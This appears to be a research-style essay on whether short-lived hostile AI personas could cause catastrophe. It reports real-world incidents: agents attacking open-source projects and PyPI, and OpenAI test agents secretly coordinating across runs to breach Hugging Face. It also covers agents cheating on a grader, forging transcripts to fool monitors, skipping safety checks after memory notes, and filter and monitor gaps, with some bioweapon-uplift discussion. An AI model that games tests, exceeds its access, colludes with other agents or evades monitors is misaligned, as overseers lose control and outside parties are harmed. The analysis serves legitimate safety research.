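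But an agent can try many projects instead of depending on one reviewer. Gooding worries that overworked projects would struggle if agents used the same approach on many of them at once. If each reviewer catches 95% of malicious changes and an agent submits one to each of 20 projects, the chance that at least one reviewer accepts is 64%, assuming they decide independently. The chance is lower if reviewers share warnings, because a discovery in one place can expose the other attempts. Demir found the agent's hidden instructions in a second project while investigating the first, and GitHub suspended an account that another run had used.

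### Which limits were luck

Neither attack came close to a catastrophe. To reach California's $1 billion threshold, the package would have had to cause about $67 million in damage on each of the 15 systems that installed it.

Some of the reasons would apply to most attacks of this kind. A new package reaches few machines compared with an update from an established supplier. PyPI checks packages automatically and can remove them. Outside code enters a project only if a maintainer accepts it, and then reaches only that project's users. Limits on run length also mattered, since the PyPI run ended while the model was preparing a further attack.

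Other limits could easily have been absent. The models found their victims through similar names, neighboring addresses and chance search results, not by choosing important targets. A fictional company's name could have matched a hospital's as easily as it matched the name of the company Opus 4.7 attacked. The PyPI package happened to reach security firms, which mostly opened it in isolated environments. In AISI's test, an outsider happened to examine a change he had no duty to check, and he persisted after two accounts told him he was wrong. AISI concluded that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on people's vigilance.

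The damage was also limited because the models' task was to find a flag, so they mostly collected passwords and data that might lead to one. As at PocketOS, a hostile model with the same access could have done more damage, such as by trying to erase the security firm's database.

### The safeguards that were off

Both tests ran without the filters that Anthropic and OpenAI use to block hacking by their public models. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, was not at all surprised that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets. The filters would very likely have stopped Anthropic's three main incidents. When Anthropic ran the transcripts through the filters on its public models, they all reacted within the first 7,000 tokens.

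The filters probably reacted so early because the instructions openly described an attack exercise. A software agent that turned hostile during routine work would have no such instructions. But Anthropic also tested the filters on the models' actions alone, and they still flagged more than 40% of turns in each transcript. One flag is enough to end a session, so the filters don't need to see the instructions to stop hacking. These tests don't show whether the filters would detect sabotage by an agent that uses only its authorized access.

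According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation and without the filters built into its public counterpart, Fable 5.

Claude Code has an automatic check that can deny an agent's individual actions, and it would have denied 66% of the actions in the PyPI run. Mythos 5 often tried to get around a denial, though only in simple ways. The same check would have denied only 7% of the internal research model's actions, apparently because its attack looked so much like a normal exercise.

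The monitoring described in Anthropic's August Risk Report reviews transcripts after the fact, and it did worst on the most serious case, the PyPI run. It flagged only about 1% of the actions there and would probably have missed the attack, because the excuses in Mythos 5's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Anthropic's argument about noticing depends on this kind of monitoring. Newer monitors that can halt a run in progress reliably caught the behavior when Anthropic tested them on the incidents.

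AISI's test also weakened the assumption that separate runs can't help each other. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge. It also left instructions for using the accounts it had created. Agents in later runs found the accounts and took them over. They didn't need to be persuaded because AISI had given all the agents the same task.

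## The Hugging Face breach and what carries over between runs

In AISI's test, a few agents took over accounts that an earlier run had created. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents shared far more and together broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for the public. Anthropic's argument assumes that a short-lived hostile persona can't pass a plan to other runs, and this breach is the best evidence so far on whether a run can.

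The agents were cheating on a test and were not trying to do harm. Like the earlier incidents, the case provides little evidence about how often a model would turn hostile.

### What happened

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a known software flaw and must use it to capture a flag. Starting on July 7, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on the test. OpenAI had cut the agents off from the internet and meant to isolate them from one another, but they all installed software through the same internal store, Artifactory. About 95% of the agents involved in the breach ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual filters against hacking.

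Some of the tasks were impossible, because the flaw gave no way to reach the flag. On July 8, an agent calling itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed that other agents could see the folders it created in Artifactory, so it created one whose name was a request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages this way. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

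The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have passed by submitting it, but they wrongly believed that an AI grader would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained by the wrong method. METR found that most of the agents attacked Hugging Face hoping to learn how this grader worked.

OpenAI's technical report gives the sequence. On July 10, an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials exposed online and posted them for the others. Early the next day, an agent uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers expose their secrets when they processed it. That afternoon, another agent got one of the servers to run its commands. In under 13 hours, the agents went from controlling a single process to having administrator access across several clusters of machines. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets and copied four private code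 repositories and some private data.

Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions and estimated that they spent roughly two and a half days inside its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company found no tampering with public models or datasets. Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials. The theft can't be undone, but neither company's account suggests damage close to California's threshold for a catastrophe.

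### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a system that uses language models to sort security alerts. When the company disclosed the attack on July 16, it didn't know whose model was responsible. OpenAI first said that its own security team had discovered the activity. But according to its technical report, the internal alert came on July 19, six days after the attack ended, and was about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI staff connected the two incidents the next day.

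Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed earlier chances to prevent the breach. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging notes through Artifactory and accessing the internet without permission. On June 27, responders traced a suspicious network scan to ExploitGym agents that were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Anthropic had expected somebody to notice a plan that spread to hundreds of runs. People at OpenAI did notice the channel before the attack began, but they underestimated it. OpenAI says its current monitoring, which reads the agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

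Some agents also learned to falsify their transcripts, making them show one command while the computer ran another. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL," but the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST." The forgeries METR found were small tests, and the steps that set them up remained visible. OpenAI states that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, which appears to conflict with METR's finding of false outputs in the transcripts OpenAI supplied. If a hostile agent used this technique, a monitor that read only its commands and their results might miss the attack.

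### One run or many

These agents weren't one another's subagents, so each ran in a separate episode, and the breach as it happened took hundreds of episodes. According to METR, one agent both posted the exposed credentials and devised the malicious dataset, but other runs then took the attack further.

Most of the runs overlapped, which made cooperation easier than it would be for a saboteur whose run ends before the next begins. But some later runs did build on what earlier ones had left. About ten hours after PHASEONE10841 opened the board, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of findings, reasoning that it could "take over research," and the new agent went on to direct hundreds of agents.

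A clearer case came on July 19, when agents running a different internal model in a separate test found a signing key that earlier agents had stolen, along with code for forging credentials. They used both to regain administrator access to Artifactory and then took control of one of OpenAI's cloud clusters. The runs that left this material took place about a week earlier, and the new agents needed no contact with them.

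It's unclear from the published accounts whether one run could have carried out the whole breach. OpenAI attributes the main chain of attacks to "an instance" of the research model, but METR attributes the malicious dataset and the first commands on Hugging Face's servers to different agents. METR also thinks the agents' group research on cheating achieved things that no single agent could have, though it admits that it's hard to tell how much the coordination helped. Later OpenAI models took over the Zero Energy range in single runs, so it's at least plausible that one run could now carry out an attack of this kind.

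The group was also fragile. Around 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment, for reasons METR couldn't determine. The notes and stolen credentials were still there, but activity fell sharply, partly because the attack had revealed nothing useful about the grader. A later set of agents rediscovered the board after July 13 and adopted some of its conventions.

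### What a run can leave behind

Agents passed notes to one another from May onward, but OpenAI replaced Artifactory on July 6, which erased the notes. Agents were posting to one another again within two days. Forlini (2026) nonetheless described the agents as having worked together for months before the attack.

Training may explain why the habit persisted. The first notes in May came from training runs. One agent needed a file it didn't have, so it wrote a message to Artifactory asking any other agent to upload it. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate through an official tool, and it believes some of them generalized this to improvised channels and that later training reinforced the behavior. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious exchanges, such as sharing data with other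 agents, became much more frequent. The agents might have reinvented the message board anyway, but OpenAI thinks training probably made the idea more obvious to them.

This complicates the idea that a run leaves no trace in the weights. The idea holds for the agent at the software company, because nobody is training it. If its developer later trained on records of its work, a hostile run could influence future models, but only if its records got past any filters the developer used. The breach is not an example of this slower kind of influence.

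Files and code can carry a plan from one run to the next much sooner. On Hugging Face's servers, the agents installed a script that checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds. Any run that could write to the dataset could send the script commands, even if it began after the run that wrote the script had ended. A saboteur could also leave behind an administrator account, a stolen key or a backdoor. A stolen key has no effect until someone uses it, but a backdoor that acts by itself doesn't require a later run.

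Shared notes and direct messages only have an effect if other agents are willing to act on them, and the agents at OpenAI were very willing. METR sampled 30 of them at random and found that 9 had received assignments that could be traced back to PHASEONE10841's successor. For most of the period, messages carried no proof of who had sent them. Some agents began signing theirs cryptographically only on July 13, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another.

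People can also carry text from one run to another. Sydney, which could search the web, treated Marvin von Hagen as a threat after he posted its rules on Twitter. A hostile persona might ask a user to post its words, or write something strange enough that people share it. This is a reasonable way to spread a character, but a poor way to organize an attack because the persona couldn't control which later runs read the post.

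### Saved memory and the Memory Trap

A memory feature automatically passes notes to the next run. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) showed that these notes can make later runs dangerous even when nobody intends harm.

The researchers gave agents 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. The first time an agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to keep asking. The agent finished the chore and saved a note to its memory. The researchers then loaded the note into a fresh session and gave the agent a simulated high-stakes task. In each task, a check would have revealed a reason not to go ahead. One task involved a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account.

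Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped the check and took the unsafe action in less than 1% of sessions. With notes, Sonnet did so in 66% to 81% of sessions and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the kind of task. The notes came only from coding chores, but they affected everyday tasks about as much as coding tasks.

The simplest explanation is that a note leaves out the circumstances in which the permission applied. Suppose the user allowed the agent to act without asking only in situation *c*₀. If the note records that condition, an agent that follows it exactly will never skip a check elsewhere. If the note says only "act without asking," the agent will skip the check in every situation *x* it meets, so the share of tasks in which it acts wrongly rises from zero to

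*P*(*x* ≠ *c*₀)

The researchers rated 599 notes and found that 93% were broader than the user's instruction. These broad notes can't be the whole explanation, because the two models still took the unsafe action in 10% to 60% of sessions when given the full transcript of the chore.

In another experiment, agents repaired outdated software tests, which is legitimate work, and kept notes on it. The researchers then gave them ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests conflict with the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Opus 4.8's cheating rate rose from 29% without the notes to 74% with them. Claude Fable 5 was barely affected, so the problem isn't inevitable in capable models.

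These experiments used simulated tasks and always loaded the note, which a real memory system might not do. They also didn't test notes written by a hostile model. But a hostile run could deliberately write the same note, saying that the user dislikes being asked for confirmation, and a filter would be unlikely to reject it. The next run would still be the ordinary assistant, only less careful, and carelessness was enough to delete PocketOS's database. The saboteur couldn't choose what went wrong or when, so this would be an unreliable way to cause a particular disaster.

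In a milder example from August 2026, reluctance about a task spread among Anthropic's own agents through a shared notebook. Agents can evidently pass attitudes toward their work to each other, as well as passwords and code.

### Whether hostile personas would work together

People disagree about whether a hostile persona would try to use any of these channels. Some think a character that a model is playing has no reason to coordinate with other copies or plan for its own survival, because it arises in one conversation and has no stake in the next. Others think a persona could come to treat other copies as allies or as future versions of itself. A scenario based on a thread by the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes misaligned personas spreading among a model's deployed copies in this way.

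We can't use the breach to decide between them, because its agents weren't playing villains. But it shows that agents can cooperate across runs without caring much about their own survival. They called one another "peers" and "the collective," and some risked their own tasks to gather information for the others. One went ahead with an experiment after another agent told it to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath," meaning it would lose its target for good. Another still had a very large budget when other agents urged it to end its run for the sake of an experiment, and it concluded that the sacrifice was rational. A persona that expects to exist for only another hour could reason the same way.

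But these agents had unusual reasons to cooperate. OpenAI had trained the research model to work with other agents, and the agents on the board were all trying to beat the same test. A hostile persona at the software company would mostly write to ordinary assistants with other jobs, which might ignore its message or report it.

The behavior of the agents at OpenAI gives little reason to expect that an agent would alert a human. Many recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and a few objected. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a private dataset. But METR's search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none tried. Some reasoned that they had no user to tell or that reporting wasn't their job. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read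 the transcripts, and warned that the model may have missed things or described the agents too charitably.

Deployed assistants may behave better. OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to compromise systems outside the test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran them with the instructions and software from its public products. However, OpenAI tested whether agents would break out on their own, not whether they would accept a stranger's request.

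A hostile persona also might not need to make other runs hostile. It could split its plan into pieces that look like normal work and post them as assignments. An agent asked to renew a credential or copy a folder might do so without knowing what the step was for. This seems more dangerous than a persona that spreads by persuasion, because it works on assistants that are behaving as their developers intended.

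### The same trigger in many runs

Copies of a model can also act alike without communicating. They have the same weights, so an input that turns one of them hostile may do the same to others. Several times during the breach, agents arrived at the same idea separately. PHASEONE10841 created the main message board without knowing that other agents had opened a smaller one about five hours earlier. Two agents independently broke out of their sandboxes on July 9, and two came up with the idea of personal mailboxes on the board a few hours apart.

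An impossible task and plenty of time also led many copies to the same misbehavior. No model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. On average, an unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as one of the others. The longer agents worked, the more likely they were to join the board. Most of those that joined found it only because they had already started looking for a way to cheat.

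A shared trigger is especially dangerous where one copy of a model checks another's work. Suppose one copy writes each software change and another reviews it, and each has a one in a thousand chance of turning hostile on a given change. If the chances are independent, both copies will be hostile only once in a million changes. But if the hostility comes from a document attached to one change in a thousand, and both copies read it, both will be hostile once in a thousand changes, and the review will add no protection.

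A company could use a different model as the reviewer or withhold the original documents from it. Either precaution could fail, because the reviewer still has to read the change, which could contain the trigger. GPT-5.6 Sol and the research model were also trained differently, yet agents running each model joined the attack on Hugging Face.

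## Biological weapons: what one conversation can and cannot finish

OpenAI's agents could pass their attack from one run to the next because everything they needed was digital. A biological attack also needs materials, equipment and living organisms, which can't be obtained with a stolen password alone. Biological weapons are therefore the strongest case for the argument that serious harm takes sustained effort.

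An attacker has to obtain a dangerous organism or the means to make one, learn to work with it safely, produce enough of it, and release it where it will reach people. Many attempts fail, and a mistake may not show for days because cells and microbes take time to grow. Anthropic says these processes require knowledge and skill, are prone to failure, and often have many bottlenecks. It therefore tests whether a model can help someone through a long project, rather than whether it will answer a single dangerous question.

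An AI could write a plan or place some orders within one episode, but people would have to do the physical work over the following weeks or months. The episode is therefore "start only" by default. Once a contagious disease has been released and is spreading, it can continue without further action, as the Slammer worm did, but an attacker reaches that point only after finishing the slow physical work.

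### A trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on how much AI helps with the laboratory part comes from a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. 77 of them had the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, with the safety filters off, while the other 76 had only the internet.

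The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks used a harmless virus to model how a scientist produces a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no technical instruction, and had to work out which materials they needed.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

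AI seemed to help more with individual tasks than with the full process. About 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 63%, and the difference was significant. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days earlier on average. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6 times, so the true effect could be a modest hindrance or a large benefit.

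The trial was also too small for such a hard set of tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned it assuming that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. They calculated afterwards that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The main result is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence that they made no difference.

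The participants with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or roughly 850 each over the eight weeks. They brought back the results of failed attempts and asked what to do next. The help therefore depended on a person remembering the project and repeatedly returning to it, which a persona that lasts for one run cannot do.

### How long inexperience will protect anyone

People often attribute results like these to tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes from laboratory work and is hard to put into words. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a study by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the think tank RAND, reanalyzed the trial using the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. It suggests that bad advice also played a large part.

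Rodriguez and colleagues looked closely at the DNA task, which began with choosing the right pieces from a list, a step that needs no manual skill. By the original count, 56 people had requested the right pieces but only 12 finished the task, which made the bench work look like the main obstacle. They found that many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and a suitable method. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, a rate of 41%, about twice the 21% that the original count implied.

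They also found that 2026 models no longer make consequential mistakes that the earlier models made, and cope better with badly written prompts. A new trial might therefore find a larger benefit. But 17 of the 29 people who had the right materials and method still failed at what was only one of the three core tasks.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), another article by SecureBio scientists, goes further, arguing that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so security experts shouldn't rely on an attacker's inexperience. The trial gives this some support, since more than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected novices to find hard. But few people in either group completed the whole core sequence. The trial also didn't test obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory or joining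 the separate tasks into one procedure, all of which a real attacker would have to do.

Whether an attack fits in a single episode depends more on time than on skill. Better advice can reduce failed attempts, and in the trial it seems to have saved about six days on one task. Even an attacker who made no mistakes would need far longer than a six-hour run.

### What Anthropic's thresholds measure

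Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophe. It reaches the second, CB-2, if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the world's few leading specialists to design and deploy a new type of weapon.

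Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 22, 2026) treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Opus 5.5 was only modestly different from the earlier Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2, including a lack of original ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only an expert would be likely to catch.

In November, Anthropic reached the same conclusion on CB-2 for Claude Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of an exercise in which people had 16 hours to solve a research problem with the model's help. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. But no report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

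Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had probably not crossed the line, but he objected that Anthropic had not made clear what score would have crossed it. He also doubted that tests like these would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. The first criticism seems fair, because if each model does slightly better than the last and nobody has set a limit in advance, the evaluators can always call the latest improvement too small to matter.

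The results suggest that weeks of desk work could fit into one run. A hostile persona might write a long, detailed plan in an afternoon. But the plan would probably contain serious errors, and its reader would have to find them. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1, people who knew how to challenge the model often caught its mistakes, while others carried them into later work. Some of the model's dose figures were guesses.

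Neither threshold measures what an AI could finish alone. A model could pass CB-2 and still leave every physical step to people.

### Laboratories that take orders

An AI without a body could try to hire others to do laboratory work. Many companies offer this service, and some laboratories use robots controlled by software. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to models connected to tools that automate laboratory work.

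An agent could easily place an order within one episode, particularly if it already buys supplies for a research company and so has an account with a supplier used to its orders. But the results would come back days or weeks later, and if an experiment failed, nobody who shared the persona's aim would be there to correct it.

Retries matter here as much as they do in a cyberattack. If a project had five outsourced stages that each worked half the time (invented figures), it would succeed about 3% of the time with one attempt per stage. Someone who could return and make up to three independent attempts at each stage would succeed about 51% of the time.

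A hostile persona could try to leave instructions for later runs, or start a program that reads each result and places the next order. That might continue the project after the run ends, but the program would also have to handle unexpected failures. A courier might routinely deliver the product, but couriers don't usually open parcels, so someone else would still have to collect it and release it.

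The remaining checks are the supplier's questions about its customer, screening of DNA orders for dangerous sequences, the agent's spending limits, and the people who receive the delivery. The epidemiologist Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes gaps in this screening and in American rules on risky research. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could design DNA that would pass screening and still work. The model met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens, and Anthropic doubted that the test predicted real success well.

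ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarizes a policy analysis that proposes nine layers of defense. According to the analysis, cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker but mostly won't stop a state, which other countries have to deter. A hostile persona limited to one conversation is in a weaker position than a lone attacker, because it can't pick up a package or continue the work the next day.

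### A person who already has the skill

Most of these obstacles shrink if the user is a trained scientist who wants to build a weapon. The scientist may already have a laboratory and need help with only a few difficult problems. The AI could then finish its part in a single conversation, but the scientist would do everything that followed.

Five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 show why the user matters. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that the company had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development." That wording describes a possible use of the research and doesn't establish that the scientists wanted a weapon. If any of them did, the danger came from people with training and a continuing aim, and it didn't require a hostile model.

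A hostile user can divide a project into innocent-looking questions, ask them in separate conversations, and put the answers together. If one model refuses, the user can try another. A user can also reopen an old chat weeks later, with the hostile persona's words still in the context window. That would be one long episode by the definition used here, but the persona would last only because the user kept coming back.

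If the model adopts a hostile persona while the user is honest, it has to persuade someone to carry out its attack. A student who asked about vaccines and received a plan for an attack would probably close the window or report it. The persona would have to appear, by chance, in a conversation with one of the very few people who had both the skill and the desire to use the plan.

A malicious user can also combine these two kinds of hostility by deliberately provoking a hostile persona. In the experiments by Lu and colleagues, instructions to play a villain made models far more likely to answer dangerous questions. The harm in such a case still comes from the user's intentions, so it gives little evidence of how often a model would turn hostile spontaneously.

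Checks on hostile users include real-time filters, controls on who may use a model without those filters, and investigations of suspicious accounts. The filters might also stop a hostile persona, since they can block dangerous text regardless of who wanted it written. Blocking a user can end their access to one company's models, but the user keeps what they have already learned. Gounder notes that no law required Anthropic to act.

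### An AI inside a working facility

Some facilities already have the organisms, equipment and trained staff. An AI working in one would start with most of the steps already done, just as an agent at CrowdStrike would have started with an update channel that took years to build. This is the most likely way for a biological harm to move from "start only" to "act finished".

How far it does so depends on what the agent controls. If it only writes protocols, a scientist still has to follow them and may notice that something is wrong. If it can change production settings or approve test results, staff might carry out a harmful change as routine work. The agent could finish its part in minutes, and patients could be harmed weeks later when the product reached them. If it directly controls the systems that contain a dangerous organism, it might cause a release during the run. This danger comes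 from delegated authority, as it did in the simulated crises, and requires no knowledge of how to make a weapon.

The filters may be weaker in these workplaces. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), biomedical organizations can apply for access to Mythos 5.2, which has more permissive biology safeguards than the public model, Fable 5.2. Vetting organizations is a sensible way to keep out hostile users, but it doesn't prevent the AI's persona from turning hostile while working for an honest laboratory.

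Protection there has to come from things the agent can't change. A mechanical lock can keep a containment door closed whatever command the software sends, and a separate laboratory can test each batch before anyone uses it. A delay between approval and release would also help, as at Railway. Few facilities hold organisms that could cause a catastrophe, so their operators could reasonably require a person to carry out any step that might let one escape.
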